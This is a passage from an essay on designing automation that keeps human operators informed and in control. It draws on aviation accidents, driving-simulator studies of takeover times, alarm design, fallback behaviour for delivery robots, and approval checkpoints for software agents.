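An estimate of the remaining margin helps the operator only if she gets it while she can still act. In two aircraft accidents, an autopilot compensated for a growing problem until it could no longer do so. In both cases, the aircraft was already rolling out of control when the pilots took over.

### Two autopilots that hid a problem

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. Its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three, and a minute and a half later it lost power completely. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, so the autopilot turned the control wheel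 to the left. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which pilots are trained to use in this situation, and could turn the wheel by at most 22.9°.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | Banked about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | Banked about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Banked about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still at the limit | Wings level, rolling right |
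| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Banked 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, captain disengages the autopilot | Banked 64° right |

The captain was watching the falling airspeed and noticed the bank only when he disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before he regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries.

The aircraft had stayed almost level for more than two and a half minutes after the engine first lagged. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign of a control problem was the position of the wheel, which the captain did not normally check. Assuming that the wheel turned steadily around that time, an alert at half of the autopilot's authority would have sounded at about 10:12:50 and given the captain two more minutes.

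The crew of Comair Flight 3272 had far less time. On 9 January 1997, the twin-propeller aircraft was descending towards Detroit with 29 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may have been unable to see had probably built up on the wings during the last five minutes. The autopilot was making a left turn when, at 15:54:10, the bank passed 20° and kept increasing. For the next 14 seconds, the autopilot turned the wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the aircraft kept rolling left.

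At 15:54:24 the aircraft's bank angle passed 45° and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The disconnect warning sounded only at that moment, and the stall warning followed a second later. Without the autopilot's correction, the aircraft rolled almost upside down and crashed, killing everyone aboard.

That stall warning was late because its threshold was set for a clean wing. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On this aircraft the warning came at 10° and a clean wing stalled at 18°. Wind tunnel tests showed that a wing section with a thin layer of rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5° or 6°, before the warning would come. Another manufacturer, ATR, lowers its warning threshold from 12.5° to 7.5° when the crew switches on the anti-icing system. A delivery robot's warning about stopping distance should likewise change when the pavement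 is wet.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was inadequate standards, procedures and minimum speeds for flight in icing, so an earlier warning was only one of the missing protections. It also recommended an alarm that sounds when the bank exceeds the autopilot's normal maximum, about 25° here. The bank passed 30° about eight seconds before the autopilot disengaged. Simulator tests indicated that the pilots could have kept control almost until that moment by reducing the wing's angle to the airflow.

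### Too much automation or too little feedback?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the China Airlines accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) to argue that the fault lay in poor feedback, not in too much automation, as people believed. He asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would be just as removed from the flying, but a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the reason.

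Two other incidents support his argument. In one, reported in 1987, a flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading without knowing what it meant. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to one side. The autopilot had been compensating for a large fuel leak, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In the other, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. He rarely answered his first officer's calls anyway, so his silence did not alert the first officer.

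Both jet crews could see the wheel's position, but a visible cue can still be easy to miss. Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer did not notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

The NTSB drew a different conclusion from the Comair accident. It recommended that pilots of propeller-driven airliners switch off the autopilot whenever they activate the anti-icing system, so that they can feel the force needed to hold the wheel. The crew of Westair Flight 7233, an aircraft of the same type, took over by hand when they felt it shudder in icing, and they recovered. This is weak evidence that manual control made the difference, because the Westair crew had also switched on their de-icing equipment and flew below their target speed for three and a half minutes before losing control, compared with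 ten seconds for Comair.

Manual control also adds work to every icy approach, though the problem it catches is rare. The delivery operator can't steer ten robots by hand, so she needs them to report how much control effort they are using to stay on course.

Norman thought that any competent programmer could write such a report for a known case, such as a wheel turning further and further. The hard part is detecting an anomaly nobody anticipated and mentioning it as naturally as a colleague would. Attempts at the time either gave too little information or behaved like a "back-seat driver". In a later essay on automated cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people who see it work for hundreds of hours stop expecting it to fail.

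### Showing the margin all the time

Designers can show the margin continuously or alert the operator when it falls below a threshold. A continuous display lets her see trends and learn how the automation normally behaves, but only when she looks at it. An alert can reach her when she is looking elsewhere, but it gives her no practice in reading the margin before the first emergency.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display for cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the car in front, but the simulated version could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. The display showed a yellow shape that moved down as the gap closed and grew as a collision came nearer. Dashed lines marked where the system reached its maximum braking.

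Twenty-four drivers used the simulator, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the car in front sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake in the more severe cases, while those with it reacted about equally fast in all of them. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none.

Seppelt and Lee also classified the moments when drivers took over as safe or unsafe. In traffic, drivers with the display took over at safe moments 16 times and at unsafe moments 35 times, compared with 6 and 31 times for drivers without it. The display therefore encouraged early action but did not reduce the number of late interventions.

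In rain, the display had no significant effect on braking. The simulated radar sometimes lost the car in front, and when it did, the shape faded to grey and froze. Drivers mostly kept the cruise control off in the rain, so they experienced few failures, and there were only 46 braking responses to compare. The result doesn't rule out that such a display could help with sensor faults.

Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they compared their display with no display, not with a warning. As an extra task, their drivers listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions, which left their eyes free. An operator who is writing an incident report might not glance at a similar display for several minutes.

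### Showing that the automation is unsure

A car that cannot calculate how much margin is left may still detect that it is less certain than usual. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers a confused face with outstretched palms when a simulated automated car was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left before a collision. They were also more aware of the situation and understood better that the system could fail.

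Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers supervise a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. These drivers took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

Drivers in Beller and colleagues' experiment trusted the automation more when it showed uncertainty, while those in Helldin and colleagues' experiment trusted it less. Either change can be appropriate, since a driver can trust a car more for showing its limits and still be less willing to let it drive unsupervised in snow. Higher trust ratings are therefore not enough to show that a display works. Designers should check whether people take over when they need to and let the automation continue when they don't.

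A later study, *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), gives a reason not to rely on a quiet display alone. It tracked the eyes of 215 people who watched entertaining videos in a simulated automated car. One group had a bar beside the video that showed the car's uncertainty, another had the video stop whenever the car was uncertain, and a third had both. The bar alone made people monitor the road less well than the video with no bar. Interruptions made people alternate between the video and the road, and worked best when the bar gave notice of them.

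The delivery operator could have a small margin indicator beside each robot on her map and an alert for any margin that needs her attention. The indicators would help her only when she is already looking at the map, so she would still need the alert.

### When to send the warning

The software should warn the operator when

time to limit ≤ time the operator needs + reserve

The time left before the limit is reached depends on the remaining margin and how fast it is shrinking. The time the operator needs runs from when the message reaches her to when her action takes effect. The reserve time covers errors in both estimates.

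Suppose robot 7 has a dragging wheel and must turn off at the last side street before a kerb it can't climb. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice the message, 40 seconds to look at the map and 90 seconds to choose and send a detour, or 2.5 minutes in all. If the designer adds a reserve of 1.5 minutes, the operator has to get the warning at least four minutes before the robot reaches the side street.

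The rule also sets the longest time for which the software can defer the warning:

longest deferral = time to limit − time the operator needs − reserve

If robot 7 is ten minutes from the side street, the software can wait up to six minutes for a breakpoint. If the forecast drops to five minutes because the robot has sped up, the software can wait only one minute. It has to recalculate the deadline as the forecast changes, rather than set it once when it creates the message.

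The designer should plan for a time that the operator meets in, say, 95% of cases, measured during her ordinary work, rather than her average time. If her typical time is 2.5 minutes, she will take longer in about half of all cases, and the reserve may not cover the slowest ones. If the 95% time is four minutes, the warning has to come 5.5 minutes before the side street.

With a longer reserve, more of the predicted problems never happen, because the robot changes route or the rain stops. Warning the operator in two stages can reduce this drawback. The software could change the colour of the robot's margin indicator ten minutes ahead and then, at the latest safe moment, send a message that asks for a decision. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two-stage warnings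 improved drivers' situation awareness and caused less stress than single warnings.

Sometimes no warning can come early enough. If sudden rain will cut a robot's visibility below its stopping distance in 20 seconds, an operator who needs 2.5 minutes to respond can't help in time. The robot has to slow down or stop by itself, and should then report to the operator what it has done.

### Why most alarms can be false

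Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a limit is truly near in one of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| Detector | Limit is near | Limit is not near |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If ten robots each ran one check a minute, the operator would get about 52 alarms in an eight-hour shift, of which four or five would be real. The next table shows what happens when the designer changes only one number.

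| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The detector catches every real case | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% of the other checks | 49% |
| The detector runs only where a limit is near in one of 50 checks | 66% |

Catching the last 5% of real cases hardly changes the share of warnings that are real. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, and so does running the detector only where trouble is likely. For example, a vehicle could check for worn brakes before a steep street rather than every minute.

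A detector can be worth having even when most of its alarms are false. With these figures, the operator deals with about 10.5 false alarms for every real one, so the detector is worth having if a missed limit does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A robot stuck on a tram line easily meets that condition, while one that arrives five minutes late may not. This calculation assumes that the operator keeps responding to alarms despite the false ones.

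### What false alarms do to the operator

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means leaving the automation alone while it is silent. In the example, a limit is near in only about one of 20,000 silent checks, but most alarms are false. The operator therefore has good reason to rely on the detector when it is silent and to doubt each alarm.

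Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent), while misses mainly reduced reliance. People who get many false alarms may conclude that the whole system is poor and start checking everything themselves. Accepting more false alarms to avoid every miss may therefore waste some of the time the alarm was supposed to save the operator.

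The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore true alarms after many false ones. Norman criticised instruments that each sound a buzzer at their own single threshold, and cited Robert Sorkin's 1989 article *Why are people turning off our alarms?* An operator who has switched off the sound will also miss the true alarms.

False alarms do not always make operators ignore true ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers can check an alert against their radar display, and they had often acted before it sounded. An operator with no quick way to check an alarm may be less able to tell which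 ones to ignore, so each alarm should show the evidence for it, such as the camera image or the robot's recent motor power.

Distrust can also outlast its cause. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, failures grew more severe and then milder during each period of rain or traffic. At the same level of failure, drivers used the cruise control less in the second half of the period than in the first. If a software update causes a week of false alarms, repairing the detector may not be enough to make the operator respond normally again. Her record of unanswered alarms could show when her responses return to normal.

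### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, indicates how probable a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms on people who had to keep a marker on target while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The alarm used colour or synthetic speech to convey how likely a signal was. It helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their load.

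Later comparisons with ordinary alarms have given inconsistent results. The example above suggests one reason. Suppose the software sorts the 1,094 alarms into two grades:

| Grade | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Possible | 35 | 959 | 3.5% |

The operator can answer "likely" alarms at once and check "possible" ones at her next breakpoint, which is a large improvement. But if she ignores every "possible" alarm, she misses 35 of the 95 real cases the detector caught. With a single grade, she might have checked more of them. Grading helps only if she has a reasonable way to handle "possible" alarms, such as reviewing a short list every ten minutes, and if those problems can wait that long.

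### What the message should contain

A useful warning states which limit is near, how soon the automation will reach it and what the operator can do. For example, a warning about robot 7 could read: "Wheel fault: can't climb the kerb in Mill Street. Last turn-off in 4 minutes. Use Park Road?" The operator can approve the detour with one button or open the map to choose another.

A vague message such as "Robot 7: motor warning" would reach the operator as quickly as a detailed one, but she would have to work out the missing details herself. The rule that triggers the warning should account for that extra time. If a vague message adds a minute to her response, the software has to send it a minute earlier, when the forecast is less certain.

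People can respond to an alert without understanding the limit behind it. A study by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, of early users of adaptive cruise control found that only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts in critical events that exceeded its limits. But only two participants knew that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. A driver who doesn't know this would have no reason to take over early when approaching stopped traffic. Naming the limit in each warning also helps the operator anticipate the next time the system will reach it.

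If the software can't identify the cause, it should report what it has measured instead of offering a guess. For example, it could display "Robot 7 is using twice its normal power on the left. Cause unknown." The flight engineer did the same when he reported a fuel discrepancy he couldn't explain, and the captain then knew where to look next.

The warning should give the time remaining no more precisely than the system can forecast it. "3 to 5 minutes" conveys the uncertainty better than a countdown from 4:00 that keeps jumping back to 4:40. But the operator also needs a deadline she can act on, so the message could show only the earliest likely time.

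### Sound, touch or vision

A visual message can include all of these details, but the operator has to be looking at it. She can hear a sound wherever she is looking, though it competes with phone calls and other alarms. A vibration can alert her during a call without disturbing the customer, but it can convey only a few simple signals.

Wang, Xing and colleagues tested vision and touch in 18 people who monitored a simulated automated car or drone. About ten seconds into each trial, a sound signalled danger, and up to three other vehicles converged from different directions. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. In one condition, participants watched camera views on three large screens. In another, the screens were off, and a vest with 40 small motors vibrated briefly for each approaching vehicle. The position of the vibration on the wearer's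 back indicated the vehicle's horizontal direction, even for vehicles ahead. For the drone, a vibration on the chest or abdomen also indicated that the danger came from above or below. The third condition combined the screens and the vest.

After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload. These are the averages for the drone, which was harder to monitor because danger could also come from above or below:

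| Condition | Situation awareness (higher is better) | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Across both vehicles, awareness was significantly higher with the vest, either alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens alone. Workload did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase. Ratings for understanding, one part of the awareness score, were highest with the screens and vest together. The vest alone did not significantly improve understanding over the screens alone.

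Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens off than on. Each vibration stands for one approaching vehicle, whereas someone searching several camera views may wonder what they have missed. In earlier work cited in the study, this questionnaire reflected people's confidence more than their knowledge, so the ratings don't show that participants located the vehicles more accurately. Every trial also contained a real danger, so the vest never raised a false alarm, and participants had no time limit for answering. Because a sound played at the start, the study tested how well touch conveys direction rather than how well it gets attention.

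In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked well for one approaching vehicle but confused people when there were several, so the researchers switched to vibrations at single points. Teaching each participant the signals took eight to ten minutes. A vest for supervising ten robots with several kinds of limit would need far more signals than anyone could reliably tell apart.

In one meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, adding touch signals helped most when workload was high. In another, vibrations worked better than visual signals for asking drivers to take over during visually demanding tasks. Adding channels is not always better, though. In one study, a vibrating seat made drivers react faster but steer less steadily.

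The delivery operator could wear a wristband with a single vibration pattern, which means that a robot needs a decision before a deadline. The screen would show which robot, which limit and how long she has. The wristband can alert her silently while she is on the phone. If she is steering another robot across a tram line, a short spoken message such as "Robot 7, four minutes" lets her keep her eyes on the crossing and decide whether she has time to finish it before responding.

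## Handing over control and acting when nobody answers

In a handover, the automation transfers control or a decision to the operator. It can't predict whether the operator will respond, so a designer has to plan for both cases.

### The steps of a handover

| Step | Driver of an automated car | Operator taking over robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a tone | Feels her wristband vibrate |
| Look | Looks up from a phone | Opens the robot's camera view |
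| Rebuild situation awareness | Finds the cars nearby and judges their speed | Works out where the robot is and what is blocking it |
| Decide | Chooses to brake or change lanes | Chooses to reverse or wait |
| Act | Turns the wheel | Sends the first command |
| Stabilise | Holds lane and speed without large corrections | Moves the robot steadily and can predict its response |

People can act before they understand the situation. A driver may grab the wheel by reflex and only then look for the reason. Most experiments measure takeover time, from the request until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. A short takeover time therefore doesn't show that the driver was in safe control.

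Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded where 30 Volvo employees looked during handovers on a public road in Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was steering. A tone signalled that participants had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel. When the tone sounded, 37% were looking at the road. One second later only 8% were, because most had turned to the instrument panel, where a message and a shrinking red bar had appeared. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving, during which a car at 80 km/h covers more than 300 metres.

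The request caused part of the delay by drawing people's eyes away from the road. The delivery software could avoid this by showing robot 7's request beside its camera view, not over it.

Drivers who take back control quickly do not always do so safely. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a study published by the UK government, cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds for regaining situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another experiment, drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

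### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies, in which takeover times averaged about three seconds. Most of that research used urgent situations, so Eriksson and Stanton tested takeovers without an emergency. Twenty-six people in a simulator, travelling at 70 mph, read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to take control. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

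Reading made drivers slower to respond and their response times more variable. However, the news site Inverse reports that times ranged from roughly 3 to 21 seconds for drivers who were reading and 2 to 25 seconds for those who weren't. The slowest response therefore came from a driver who wasn't reading, so a ban on reading would not have prevented it.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but individual means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies showed these effects:

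| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers who have more time before the limit take longer because they use it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their posture. The mean of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A long takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was careful, and times measured in emergencies are a poor guide to calm handovers. Eriksson warned that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from emergency studies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in ordinary traffic.

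Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. The averages also left out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Many participants took control several times in one session, whereas a car owner's first request to take over might come after months of uneventful driving.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Takeover times are skewed, with many fast responses and a few very slow ones. They can be modelled with a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, with a mean of three seconds and a standard deviation of two, close to the figures in Eriksson and Stanton's review.

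| Time allowed | Drivers who have not responded, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds (the average) | 380 |
| 7 seconds | 45 |
| 10 seconds | 11 |
| 16 seconds | 1 |

A design based on the average would fail more than a third of the time. One based on the 99th percentile would allow about ten seconds for the first response, plus time for the driver to stabilise the car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer, like the reserve in the rule for timing a warning. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Budgets can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour software that predicts each driver's takeover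 time and adds a buffer. The predictions would have to work for unusually slow drivers, who are the hardest to predict and need the extra time most.

No percentile covers everyone. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages can't establish a safe time budget. The chosen percentile determines how often the automation uses its fallback, the safe action it takes by itself when nobody responds. In the example, a fleet that sends 5,000 requests a day with a ten-second limit would need the fallback about 55 times a day, so engineers should test it as a routine function.

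### Operators who are not in the vehicle

A remote operator has to reconstruct more of the situation than a driver who has been sitting in the car. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) explains that remote operators get no feedback from the pedals and find it very hard to judge speed, acceleration and slope. The network also delays the picture. If the picture is 0.3 seconds old, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second is 45 centimetres further on than it appears.

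*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) measured remote drivers' response times using a real 40-tonne truck that carried goods between two sites in north-east England. Drivers who had been monitoring the truck took 2.9 seconds on average to respond to a request. Those who had been reading on a tablet took 8.2 seconds, and took 4.2 seconds longer to make "go" or "no go" decisions. A hand movement or spoken reply could count as a response, so the figures don't include the time to gain stable control.

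The truck stopped before it handed over control, so a slow response mainly caused a delay. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar process, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle notifies the operator while it brings itself to a safe state. She connects, assesses the situation and takes over once the vehicle is safe, either driving it herself or giving it instructions. After she returns control, she watches it drive for a while before disconnecting.

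The experts left open whether the operator should request control or the vehicle should switch to remote operation by itself and wait for commands. For the delivery robots, it seems safer for the operator to press "take control" and for the robot to stay in control until it confirms the change. Otherwise the robot could stop avoiding pedestrians before the operator starts.

### What the rules require

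UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads and let the driver do other things. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, the system has to manage all situations while it is active, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a transition demand and immediately suspends any on-board display the driver is using for other activities. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the system must be able to bring the car to a stop, a fallback termed a minimum-risk manoeuvre in the regulation.

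Automated lane keeping systems were originally limited to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, explains that the higher limit applies only to systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable in a traffic jam but is very dangerous in fast traffic.

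On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that need no driver. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have a safety management system and make a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one of the two adopted texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and notes late changes to its fallback requirements. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote.

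National rules on remote operators are less settled. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* defines a vehicle as driving itself if no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. Read literally, this excludes a car that someone has to watch from a remote desk. In the United States, Senator Markey was still calling for federal oversight of remote assistants in 2026. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argued that the standard classifications of automated driving should include remote operators, so that regulators could set requirements for their training and equipment.

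### Choosing a fallback

A delivery robot has five main options when the operator does not answer:

| Fallback | When it suits the robot | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | It can no longer detect obstacles | It blocks a crossing |
| Move aside and hold | There is a safe space nearby | Its battery runs down while it waits |
| Return | It has just travelled the route back safely | The fault gets worse on the way |
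| Continue with reduced ambition | It can still work at a lower speed or on an easier route | The fault is worse than estimated |
| Try another person | Somebody else has time | The same problem has made that person busy |

Moving to a safer place carries a risk, while staying in a bad place does more harm the longer it lasts. A designer can compare the options with

expected harm = harm from getting there + harm per minute there × minutes until help arrives

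Suppose robot 7 loses confidence in its route halfway across a tram line. If it stops there, it causes 50 units of expected harm a minute. If it continues slowly to the far kerb, it has a 2% chance of an accident that causes 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. Waiting at the kerb adds 0.1 units a minute. Stopping is better only if help arrives within about 24 seconds. If help takes four minutes, stopping causes 200 units of expected harm and continuing causes about 20.

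The calculation changes if the camera has failed, because the risk of continuing blind is far above 2%. The robot therefore has to check which of its parts still work before it chooses. Its fallback also can't depend on whatever has just failed. For example, a robot that has lost its connection can't get a parking place from the dispatch software, so it needs to store a list of safe places.

Smith has pressed for a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition" in the industry's classification of automated driving. A level 4 vehicle has to reach safety without a person's help. In his view, a vehicle arguably should not qualify for that level if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

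### When many fallbacks happen at once

A fallback that is safe for one robot can cause harm when ten use it at once. If heavy rain sends all ten to shelter under the same archway, they could block it for pedestrians and wheelchair users. If all ten return to the depot, they may run out of charge while they queue for two charging points. In the San Francisco blackout, waiting robotaxis added to the congestion.

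Calling another person can fail in the same way. Suppose two operators each supervise ten robots, a storm stops all twenty, and any request that nobody has started to answer after two minutes goes to the other operator. If each answer takes 1.5 minutes, each operator has finished one request by then and started a second. Each operator's remaining eight requests go to the other, so neither queue gets shorter, and both operators now have robots in streets they don't know. The software should transfer a request only if the expected wait for the other operator is shorter, and the robot should already be in a safe place before the transfer.

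Dispatch software can limit how many robots use each shelter and spread out their return. It should also work out which robot to move first when several block one another. For this reason, Smith criticises designs that treat each vehicle as independent. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover what happens when communications fail or when assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. Such a plan could assign each robot a different shelter in advance, in case the network fails.

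### Pausing a software agent

A software agent can also cause problems by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent needs a decision while moving customer records to a new database. If it stops halfway through a record, that customer may have an address in one database and unpaid bills in the other. If it has locked the records to prevent changes, staff can't update them until someone answers.

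The agent should pause at a consistent state, meaning that the data follow rules such as keeping each customer's details complete and in one place. Before pausing, it should finish or undo its changes to the current record and release its locks.

It can also save checkpoints, which are records of its progress from which it can resume or go back. Frequent checkpoints take time, but with infrequent ones the agent loses more work when it has to stop suddenly. If stops come at random, a good interval is roughly

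√(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between stops)

If saving takes 0.2 minutes and the agent has to stop suddenly every 90 minutes on average, it should save about every six minutes.

The agent should also leave steps that can't be undone until the operator has approved them. It can copy the records, test the copy and switch to the new database while keeping the old one, so that the operator can still switch back. It should delete the old database last, after she has approved the deletion. Emails and payments should also wait for approval, because restoring a checkpoint does not recall an email or return money.

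If nobody answers, the agent can continue with other reversible work or restore the last checkpoint. The operator's answer may arrive after the situation has changed. For example, if the agent proposes a plan on Wednesday and she approves it on Friday, staff may have edited the records in between. Each question should therefore identify the checkpoint it refers to, and the agent should compare the current data with that checkpoint before acting on the answer.

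### Abrupt and gradual transfer

*Emergency, Automation Off* tested abrupt transfers of control on drivers who were watching a video. Automated driving switched off two, five or eight seconds before a hazard. Few drivers got past the hazard safely with two seconds, but most did with five or eight. Because some still failed, the result gives a lower limit for the time people need, not a safe value.

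A gradual handover spreads its steps over a longer period. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, some drivers received a request to monitor the road 30 seconds before they had to take over. With the request, drivers mostly looked at the road less than half a second after the takeover alert, compared with about two seconds without it, and their times varied less. The early request gives people time to look and understand before they have to act, although looking at the road sooner doesn't by itself prove that they drove better.

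Robot 7 could slow down and open its camera view for the operator, then let her choose a direction while it still avoids obstacles. It would hand over full manual control last, and only if she needed it. But both may correct the same error. If she steers left around a bin while the robot also moves left, it could end up in the road. The screen has to show which of them controls speed, direction and braking at each stage. A gradual transfer also takes time, so it can't replace a fallback when the limit is seconds away.

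### Does a last-second takeover count as a safeguard?

A person who must take over within seconds should not count as a safeguard, because many people can't respond that quickly and the automation tends to fail in situations that are hard to understand. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane.

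Counting on the person to step in can also hide how dangerous a system is. Suppose that once every 10,000 hours, a car gets into a situation where it will crash unless the driver intervenes. If its designers assume that drivers prevent 99% of these crashes, they will predict one crash every million hours. If drivers with two seconds' notice actually prevent only 20%, there will be one every 12,500 hours, or 80 times as many.

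People do prevent accidents, often before the automation issues a takeover request. In Bazilinskyy and colleagues' experiment, eight professional driving assessors rode through traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself. They took control 43 times without a request and generally kept watching the traffic even when the system was active. Drivers in real cars can also take over quickly. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

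This evidence supports giving people the means to intervene, but not relying on them to do so. The assessors were experts whom the researchers had told to monitor the system, but a driver who is allowed to read may not notice anything before the alert. Regulation No. 157 lets the driver override the system at any time and also requires the system to be able to stop the car without the driver.

A designer can rely on the operator only for responses that tests show she can make in the time available, while doing her ordinary work. If the delivery operator takes up to four minutes to respond in 95% of cases, the robots have to handle more urgent problems by themselves. They should still have a remote stop button, because she may be watching robot 3 when a child runs in front of it.

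## Reporting changes in mode, plan or software

Automation that works perfectly can still surprise an operator who doesn't know that its behaviour has changed. Suppose an overnight update makes the delivery robots leave parcels with a neighbour when they find a locked gate, instead of asking the operator what to do. No robot is faulty or near a limit, but when a customer phones about a missing parcel, she will tell him that the robot must still be waiting outside.

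A change is substantive if it alters what the operator should expect or do. A 20-second shift in robot 7's arrival time is not substantive, because she would do nothing differently. The guide by McDermott and colleagues has a group of requirements on directing attention to "changes and their implications". The implications are harder to report than the changes. A sensor can detect that the rear camera is dead, but the operator needs to know that the robot can't back out of a narrow alley.

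| Kind of change | Example | What it alters for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Mode or division of labour | The software starts planning detours itself | She can stop planning them, but must know which ones it planned |
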